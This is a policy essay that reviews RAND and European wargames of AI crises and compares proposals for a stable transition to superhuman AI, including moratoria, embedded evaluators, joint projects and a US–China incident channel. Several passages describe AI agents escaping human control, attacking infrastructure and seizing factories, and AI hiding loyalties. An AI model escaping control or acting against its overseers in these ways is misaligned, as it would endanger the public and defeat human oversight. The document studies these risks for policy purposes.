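Since 2025 RAND has run two-hour exercises called "Day After AGI" to find out what officials would need in an AI crisis. Typically 10 to 16 people play the US president's most senior security advisers. They read about a crisis, debate what to recommend, and then learn how it has developed. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of one of these exercises. Of the 50 players, 7 were current or former senior decision-makers in the US government, 10 were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

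In the first half, hackers take over self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. In Los Angeles 26 people die, and nobody knows who is responsible. What the players wanted to do depended almost entirely on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | What it would require of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan | Nothing, since China would be the enemy |
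| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Membership |
| AI that has escaped human control | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Close cooperation |

A government can't easily mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time. If the president thought there was a 40% chance that China was responsible, a 40% chance that it was escaped AI and a 20% chance that it was terrorists, any response aimed at just one suspect would probably be wrong. The players resorted to steps that would help in every case, such as protecting infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres.

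A week later in the game, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were seizing factories. In two sessions they discussed what to tell the public but never agreed. Some wanted citizens to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to end the crisis. The players also doubted that the government could shut down selected systems without help from the companies that made them, or understand the AI without experts from private laboratories.

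Another game, Cyber Surprise, was about a rival that might be getting ahead. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a commentator's account of six sessions in 2025, describes how American spies discover that China has an AI that can repair software extremely quickly. The US starts to lose access to Chinese networks as China fixes their weaknesses. Then cyberattacks hit American banks, factories and telecoms, and Taiwan suffers disruptions just before a typhoon. The evidence points to China but isn't conclusive.

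Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese AI or use their remaining access before it vanished, and several saw the situation as "use it or lose it". Some suggested stealing the model. The players had little reliable information about what the Chinese system could do or how far comparable American models had come. China's first move in the scenario was to repair its own software, which a country would also do if it only wanted to stop others from spying on it. The players' wish to act before losing access is the kind of pressure that makes preventive attacks tempting.

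*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France had trouble deciding whether there was a crisis. In the scenario, criminals were using an AI model funded by the officials' own government to carry out cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for declaring a national crisis and had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them about the risks. Acting against the developer would also have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong project.

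In the games described in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, China spreads propaganda about AI taking jobs and being unsafe, then physically attacks AI facilities in the United States. Players concluded that the propaganda worked because people already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because it was convincing. They also struggled to distinguish protest from foreign interference. That creates a risk that a government will treat worried citizens as enemy agents, which would give them a much stronger reason to fight it.

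RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* summarises 26 games about economic disruption. In nearly all of them, players warned that AI could eliminate whole categories of jobs faster than retraining or unemployment schemes could respond. They also thought that governments could run short of money just when more people needed help. Suppose a country has an income of 100, with 60 going to wages and 40 to profits, and taxes wages at 30% and profits at 15%. It collects 24. If AI raises income to 120 but wages fall to 40, the country still collects only 24. Players also worried that a few AI companies might become powerful enough to resist oversight. They found no easy way to choose between speeding up AI to keep pace with China, which could worsen unrest at home, and slowing down, which could mean losing ground abroad.

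These games can't show how likely a crisis is or whether it would escalate, because RAND wrote the scenarios and usually made things worse in the second half. Nobody played the Chinese government, and a player who recommends sabotage doesn't face its consequences. Most of the Robot Insurgency players were analysts, so some might not have known about plans the government already has. But one of the four sessions consisted entirely of current and former officials, and doubts about shutting down vulnerable systems came up in every session. The games are better evidence of what information officials would want but be unable to get than of what they would finally do.

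### The comparison with industrialisation

Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, thought the attack on Altman's house was most likely carried out by a disturbed individual, but he saw a parallel with the Second Industrial Revolution of the late 1800s and early 1900s. Then, as now, technology moved quickly, people were anxious and institutions lagged. Workers who had left the fields for long shifts in dangerous factories came to resent the owners. Tomic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that "it took us about 50 years to figure it out, and two world wars".

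In this period, anger about the harm from new technology turned into a struggle over control. Many workers joined the early labour movement, which bargained with employers, while communists and anarchists challenged the owners' right to be in charge at all. But the world wars also had other causes, so the period doesn't show that technology alone causes upheaval on that scale. Jackson (2026), in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, more cautiously says that serious enough job losses from AI could lead to a violent backlash like those in some past technological revolutions.

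Some differences make the present less worrying. American voters can use local ballots to restrict an industry, as they did in November, and rich countries have welfare systems that Tomic's industrial workers mostly lacked. But one important difference makes it more worrying. Factory owners needed large numbers of workers, so workers could strike, and over time they won better pay and conditions. If AI could do most jobs, workers would lose that power. The adjustment might also have to happen much faster, in about five years rather than Tomic's 50 if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about the pace of technology.

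### If AI spreads slowly

The best reason to expect less upheaval is that new technology usually takes a long time to change how people work. Jackson cites a 2026 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, in which only about a quarter of companies already using AI made at least moderate use of AI agents, and one in five had mature rules for governing them. He argues that the benefits to the country that first builds very advanced AI would build up over years, and that accidents and disruption would reduce them. A country that started later but handled the damage better could end up ahead, which would make coming second less frightening.

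Job losses would also be easier to absorb if they were spread over more years. Suppose AI eliminates 30% of jobs. If people work for about 40 years, roughly 2.5% of workers retire each year. Over 30 years, the economy would lose 1% of its original jobs each year, and retirements could cover all of these losses if they fell in the right occupations. Over five years, it would lose 6% each year, and more than half of the people affected would have to find other work or another income.

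Slow adoption of AI would do less to prevent a struggle over control than to delay job losses. People near data centres bear the burdens of building AI long before most of them see any benefit. The man accused of attacking Sam Altman's house feared what AI might become, so his fear didn't depend on AI affecting his job. And a company can use its strongest models for its own research while everyone else is still learning to use older ones. Officials who judged the danger by unemployment figures would see little reason to prepare. They might learn how far the company had come only after its rivals, or another government, had begun to react.

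## Which arrangements could make the transition more stable?

Officials and companies could agree in advance on arrangements that make a struggle for control less likely or less harmful. An arrangement can reduce what the winner gains, so that coming second matters less. It can make promises believable, so that nobody has to rely on the winner's good character. It can also allow more time for research, laws and diplomacy, or limit the damage if people fight anyway. But somebody has to run each arrangement, and people may fight over who does.

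### A verified moratorium

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controllably and the public strongly supports building it. Signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

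The statement doesn't specify who would enforce the ban. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, objected that it was too vague to turn into policy. Critics also asked how scientists could agree that a system was safe if nobody was allowed to build one, and feared that any body strong enough to enforce the ban worldwide would have the kind of power that the signatories wanted no one to have. Evidence from weaker systems might answer the question about safety, but the worry about the enforcer is harder to dismiss.

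A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, monitor those above 10^22, and require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips where inspectors could watch it. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them running continuously would need about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and two years to reach the ban. By most estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4, which finished training in 2022, took about 20 times the 10^24 limit, so the treaty would forbid companies from repeating training runs they completed years ago.

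Inspectors could check some of this much more easily than the rest:

- **Chips.** Very few factories can make the best ones, so a treaty could count them as they leave, although it would also have to find those already sold.
- **Large data centres.** They use as much electricity as a town, and satellites can see them.
- **Training runs.** Inspectors would need records from inside the data centre to tell a forbidden run from ordinary customer services.
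- **Better algorithms.** A few people can develop them on paper or on a small number of chips.

Better algorithms would gradually weaken the cap. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, then after four years a training run within the cap could achieve what would have taken 81 times as much computing power at the start. The draft treaty therefore also restricts some research, which would be more intrusive to enforce than any limit on chips.

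A moratorium would buy more time than any other proposal, but the benefit of being first to control superhuman AI would be as large as before. Cheating would also bring a bigger advantage than it does in a race, since a secret project that ran for a year while everyone else had stopped would come out a year ahead. Ending the moratorium could be dangerous too. If factories kept working and the stock of chips doubled every year, a three-year ban would end with eight times as many chips as when it began, ready for use in a new race. A country that is behind when the ban begins may also think its rival designed the ban to keep it behind. When American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to US export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S.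 and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that China naturally saw any American proposal for limits as a trap.

### Slowing down behind a coalition's lead

Dario Amodei's proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) is milder, and he says progress would still seem fast under it. According to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express), each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models become critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk. He acknowledges that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government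 support.

Amodei also insists that China must not overtake the United States and its allies, so the plan depends on the size of their lead. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and agree to work at half speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and lasts 18 months, during which the Americans make nine months of progress. The slowdown has given them nine extra months, the same as their original lead. To gain two extra years, they would need a two-year lead, China's agreement, or some way to slow China down. Amodei favours tighter limits on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against theft, and measures to stop rivals from training their models on the outputs of American ones.

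Those measures are also the plan's biggest diplomatic problem. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology", and Trump rejected the slowdown, repeating his slogan about winning. A slowdown is unlikely to calm either government if Washington sees it as surrender and Beijing sees it as containment.

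Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also raises a domestic objection. He agrees that a handful of companies racing for customers and investors is likely to produce the worst outcomes, but asks why the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares when its chief executive proposed that everyone slow down. A slowdown that benefits the leading company may be proposed sincerely and still look like an attempt to keep its lead.

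In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that a leading company can get its competitors to improve their practices. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in adopting them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that this often has good effects, but points out that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to have this influence, which draws others into the race.

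The wider idea behind the plan is that one trusted group should reach superintelligence first and use its lead well. In 2024 Amodei called such a group an "entente" of democracies, which would get ahead by securing its supply of chips and then offer to share the benefits with countries that supported it. This could make winning the race less valuable to those who joined. Everyone else would have only trust to rely on, and signals of restraint are hard to make believable. Karl Mueller of RAND, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, warns that foreign audiences can nearly always find some action that fits their existing suspicions. But he suggests that even a group that excluded China might reassure Beijing a little if Chinese leaders thought America's allies would moderate it. A coalition would therefore do better to give its members real votes than to ask them to endorse American decisions.

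### Assessors inside the companies

Part of Amodei's first step already exists. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In mid-November OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

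These assessors can embarrass the companies they review. In November, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's progress was speeding up. A company that wanted only approval would probably not have invited that criticism. But both arrangements began with the company's consent, and redactions can hide what outsiders most need to know, as when METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress was redacted.

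The White House accord is moving in the same direction more slowly. On 3 December its six signatories agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal monitoring team by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They aim to have minimum standards for internal controls, and a first review by an independent committee of each board, by 31 January 2027.

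Assessors make some promises believable, such as a promise to test a model before using it. They help less with the question of who controls an AI, because one that passes every safety test can still obey the wrong person. Their agreements could cover this by requiring checks for hidden loyalties and a record of who may give a model instructions. But a foreign government has little reason to trust an American nonprofit that depends on an American company's permission. Honest reports may even alarm that government, since it can read findings such as METR's that Anthropic was speeding up.

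### One project for everyone

Governments could replace the competing developers with a single project instead of monitoring them. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would share the benefits and enforce a moratorium on advanced AI development by everyone else. With no rival close behind, the project could take as long as it needed for safety.

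If several governments shared control of a superhuman AI, each would have less to gain by competing for it, since none could control it alone. If the AI ran only when several of them approved, a government that wanted to break its promises and misuse it would need accomplices. For example, engineers could encrypt the model and give each government part of the key.

The difficulty is that the country hosting the computers could seize the model. American planners in 1946 could hope to spread nuclear plants among several countries, but one copy of a finished model is as good as the original, so a host that broke the encryption or forced the engineers to help would gain the whole model at once.

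Members would also have to agree on how to divide the votes. Suppose the United States and China have 40 votes each, a bloc of other countries has 20, and a decision needs 51. Any two of the three can form a majority, so the bloc has as much formal power as either superpower, which neither superpower would like. If both superpowers had a veto instead, the project might be unable to decide anything, leaving its staff to make the important choices.

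A joint project could therefore move the struggle for control inside the project, where countries would compete for seats, senior posts and places for their scientists. Countries left out would face a monopoly with no competitor to turn to. The project would also be the most valuable target in the world for anyone planning a coup.

### Promises to share the gains

Other proposals leave the companies in charge and try to reduce the harm to those who lose the race. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the common good principle, which holds that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He noted that a company could adopt a version of it at almost no cost by promising to give away profits above some enormous level, which it would be very unlikely to reach.

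O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) developed this into a legal proposal in *The Windfall Clause*. A company would sign a binding contract to donate part of any profits that were very large relative to the world economy. For example, it might promise nothing on profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of any above 10%. If world output were $120 trillion and the company earned 3% of it, or $3.6 trillion, in a year, it would owe about $490 billion for that year, or about $60 for every person alive.

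The main advantage of a windfall clause, a company's promise to share extreme profits, is that companies can agree to it before anyone knows who will win. At that stage, each company gives up a small chance of a fortune and gains some protection against a rival's victory. But because the promise costs little when it is made, it is weak evidence of good character, and the winner will have a strong reason to escape it once the money is due. The closest thing to a trial was not encouraging. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any further gains going to the nonprofit. In October 2025 it replaced the cap with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit a stake of about 26%. The nonprofit now gains at every level of success, but it no longer receives everything above a cap.

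A contract that outside beneficiaries could sue to enforce would be harder to undo. Even so, a company that used superhuman AI to gain power, without selling much, might report no windfall. The clause could settle disputes about money, such as those with workers who expect to lose their income, but it would not give citizens or governments a say in what the AI does. It could also start new disputes over who counts the profits and who receives them, especially if the company's home state took the money first.

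### Giving the technology to everyone

Sam Altman has proposed sharing AI widely so that nobody controls it alone. If everyone had roughly the same AI, no one would gain much of an advantage by controlling it, and rivals could check one another.

One objection to wide distribution is that it would put dangerous abilities in more hands. James Fearon thinks this threat, along with mass manipulation that breaks down social trust, is a greater danger to national security than one country's dominance. Suppose each holder of a powerful model has a 0.5% chance each year of using it for a catastrophic attack, or of having it stolen by someone who does. The chance of at least one attack in a year is then about 2.5% with five holders and about 92% with 500. Better defences could lower the risk from each holder, and wide distribution would help defenders too, but building a defence against an engineered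 disease takes much longer than planning an attack.

Equal access to a model would also not give countries equal power. The same free model could do about five times as much work in the United States as in China, because the United States has many more AI chips.

Stability also depends on how a developer distributes the AI. If it publishes the model, anyone can run it, remove its safeguards and keep it for good. If it sells access over the internet, it can block criminals, but it can also cut off anyone else, so its customers share the benefits without sharing control. For dangerous models, selling access is the better choice, provided a law or an independent body limits the reasons a company may refuse service. Publishing them seems more likely to cause a struggle for control than to prevent one, because a single disaster could lead frightened governments to seize the laboratories.

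### A cartel to keep military AI recognisable

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose chapter also appears in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, think governments can't limit AI itself. They place it in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military versions look the same and inspectors could tell them apart only by seeing a country's commercial and military secrets. Nuclear inspections work better because inspecting a power station reveals little about a country's armed forces.

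They suggest keeping military uses of AI recognisable instead. Policy has separated similar technologies before. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles to hardened underground silos to survive an attack, and kept the space rockets on open launch pads. Observers could then tell them apart, although neither country made the change for that reason.

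The leading AI states and companies would form a cartel and agree on visible differences between military and civilian AI. Military systems might carry a digital mark, run on special chips in isolated networks, or have to show the reasoning behind their decisions. Members would sell military AI only to countries that followed the rules, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, attaches conditions to nuclear sales. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, including access to government contracts and help with compliance costs.

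The cartel would make promises easier to check and might limit mistakes in a crisis. But a cheating member would leave its weapons unmarked, and to find them among civilian systems, inspectors would need the intrusive access that Vaynman and Volpe hoped to avoid. They reply that early rules make later cheating harder, and cite Iran, whose nuclear work was harder to hide because it had already accepted inspections.

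Their assumptions now look more dated than their argument. In September 2025 they expected AGI in five to ten years, only small gaps between the major powers, and breakthroughs that would soon become public. Companies now keep some of their best models internal, and some forecasters expect AGI much sooner. The cartel would also miss the most worrying kind of system, an AI that does research in an ordinary commercial data centre and has no military purpose until somebody gives it one. And it would deliberately have two classes of member, which countries outside it could come to resent as an attempt to keep them weak.

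### Getting ready to absorb a shock

Two proposals from RAND assume that competition will continue and aim to make losing a round survivable. One is Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout. In nuclear strategy, a force that can ride out an attack doesn't have to fire at the first warning, because it will still exist afterwards. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry hard to cripple in the same way, and to develop ways to counter the weapons that a rival's AI might produce. Their goal is to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes and to leave leaders with as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

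Mazarr calls his version Resilient Equilibrium, and offers it as an alternative to MAIM's threats of sabotage. It has four parts:

- The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and the United States shows restraint in using new abilities.
- Each side learns as much as possible about the other's progress, and about accidents and misuse.
- The United States keeps investing so that it doesn't fall decisively behind.
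- Society prepares for attacks and accidents by protecting power grids, strengthening cybersecurity, dispersing data centres and planning for disasters.

The last part matters most to Mazarr. He expects gradual progress, so he worries less about one country suddenly disarming another than about a growing series of separate dangers, such as a terrorist's pathogen or a model that causes harm on its own. Threatening a rival's data centres would not address these dangers.

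Mueller points out that most measures that make a country more resilient give it little new power to attack, so they need not frighten anyone, and that the ability to trace a covert attack to its source seems to help in every case. But these measures cost money, and private companies own most of the American AI industry. Suppose a company can put all its chips on one site, or spread them over five sites and lose 10% of their output, and that an attack would destroy one site. If the chance of an attack is 5%, the single site gives an expected output of 95 and the five sites about 89. The company will spread out only if it puts the chance above roughly 12%. The country has more to lose than the company does, so the government would probably have to pay the company to spread out or require it to.

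The other parts are riskier. Each side would have to spy harder to be well informed, and spies who find a model may also steal or sabotage it. A promise to avoid falling decisively behind looks to the other side like racing. Weapons to counter a rival's AI could also be useful for attacking it. Mazarr himself says there is too little trust for promises to solve the problem. If AI gave one country a decisive lead within weeks, society's preparations would have little time to help. But for the slower, messier course he expects, resilience is the most worthwhile of the proposals, because it helps even if no rival ever attacks.

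Mueller also suggests an easy step for whoever is ahead, which is to stop overselling AGI as a military revolution while a rival is nervous about it. The US government can follow this advice only in part, because companies and investors promote the claim much more loudly and profit from it.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Talks between the US and Chinese governments have moved faster since Anthropic announced its Mythos model. The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026 that alarm over the model in both capitals had led officials to explore an emergency channel, an idea dating from a 2023 meeting in California. In September, after a summit in Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical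 except that Washington calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit produced no formal AI agreement.

In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the US and China to exchange good practice in testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not take major military actions by itself (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but no written statement from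 the talks contained it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. They have yet to define a "major" action, or say whether an officer who approves an AI's recommendation in three seconds counts as involved.

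The incident channel is more concrete but also unfinished. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who thinks a likely reason to call would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Each government would first need a law or system requiring its companies to report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree how serious an incident must be to justify a call. Without such reporting, the officials on the line might know less than the engineers, as Australia's government did for three months after the Medicare breach.

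A call alone is also weak evidence of innocence, because a deliberate attacker would claim it was an accident too. Suppose an American agent shuts down a Chinese hospital, and Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that Washington did it on purpose. An apology alone should leave that estimate at 30%. But suppose an innocent government would hand over the agent's records 90% of the time and a guilty one only 20% of the time. If the records arrive, Beijing's estimate should fall to about 9%. The channel will be much more useful if the two sides decide in advance what evidence a caller must send.

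Rivalry has continued alongside the talks. Days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, in The Straits Times, reports that China threatened countermeasures. Trump's position is unclear. He told Fox News that both leaders want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, yet VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up.

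Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where Britain takes over the group's presidency. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, hopes to conclude an AI safety pact by the next summit, in Manchester in November 2027, according to a Politico report summarised by the Greek news site Enikos. He will need the consent of both the United States and China. Although reaching a pact in a year would be quick for diplomacy, it would be slow compared with the pace of AI development.

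### Comparing and combining the proposals

| Proposal | Shrinks the prize? | Makes promises believable? | Buys time? | Limits damage? | How it could start a struggle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified moratorium | No | Yes, if inspectors catch cheats | Yes, the most | No | Secret projects, or a rush when it ends |
| Slowdown behind a coalition's lead | Only for its members | Partly | About as much as the lead | No | Outsiders see containment |
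| Assessors inside companies | No | Yes, on safety | A little | A little, by spotting problems early | Their findings alarm rivals |
| Joint international project | Yes | Yes, if no member can use the AI alone | Yes | No | Members fight for control, or the host seizes it |
| Windfall clause | Yes, for money | Weakly | No | Yes, for people who lose income | Disputes over who counts and who receives |
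| Wide distribution | Yes | Not needed | No | No, it may add to it | A disaster leads to seizures |
| Military AI cartel | No | Partly | No | Yes, by reducing mistakes | Excluded countries resist |
| AGI Rideout and Resilient Equilibrium | Somewhat | A little | Yes, in a crisis | Yes | Spying and counter-weapons look hostile |
| US–China incident channel | No | Only with evidence attached | Yes, in a crisis | Yes | One side uses it to deceive |

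Some of these arrangements are easy to combine. Resilience, an incident channel and assessors inside companies require little trust, and each makes the others more useful. For example, assessors can report incidents for discussion through the channel. A windfall clause can be combined with almost any of the others. The slowdown needs assessors to show that companies are keeping to it. The moratorium and the joint project need to be combined, because the project provides a safe way to build the technology and the ban prevents others from competing with it.

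Other arrangements conflict with each other. A developer can't publish its strongest models and join a moratorium. A coalition that uses its lead to contain China will find it hard to bring China into a joint project later, although it could offer terms early, before its lead has frightened anyone. MAIM requires data centres to remain vulnerable to sabotage by rivals, while AGI Rideout and Resilient Equilibrium would protect them. Mueller argues more generally that a country can't both protect itself as much as possible and stay vulnerable enough to reassure its rival. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) want people who favour rival strategies to identify what those strategies share, including the need for enough stability among competing powers to put anything else in place.

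Governments could start work on tracking advanced chips before choosing among a moratorium, a joint project and an international slowdown, because all three depend on knowing where the chips are and a tracking system would take years to build. The United States already wants to know where its chips go, mainly to keep them away from China. China is unlikely to help with a register used for that purpose, so the two governments would first have to agree on what inspectors could do with the information.
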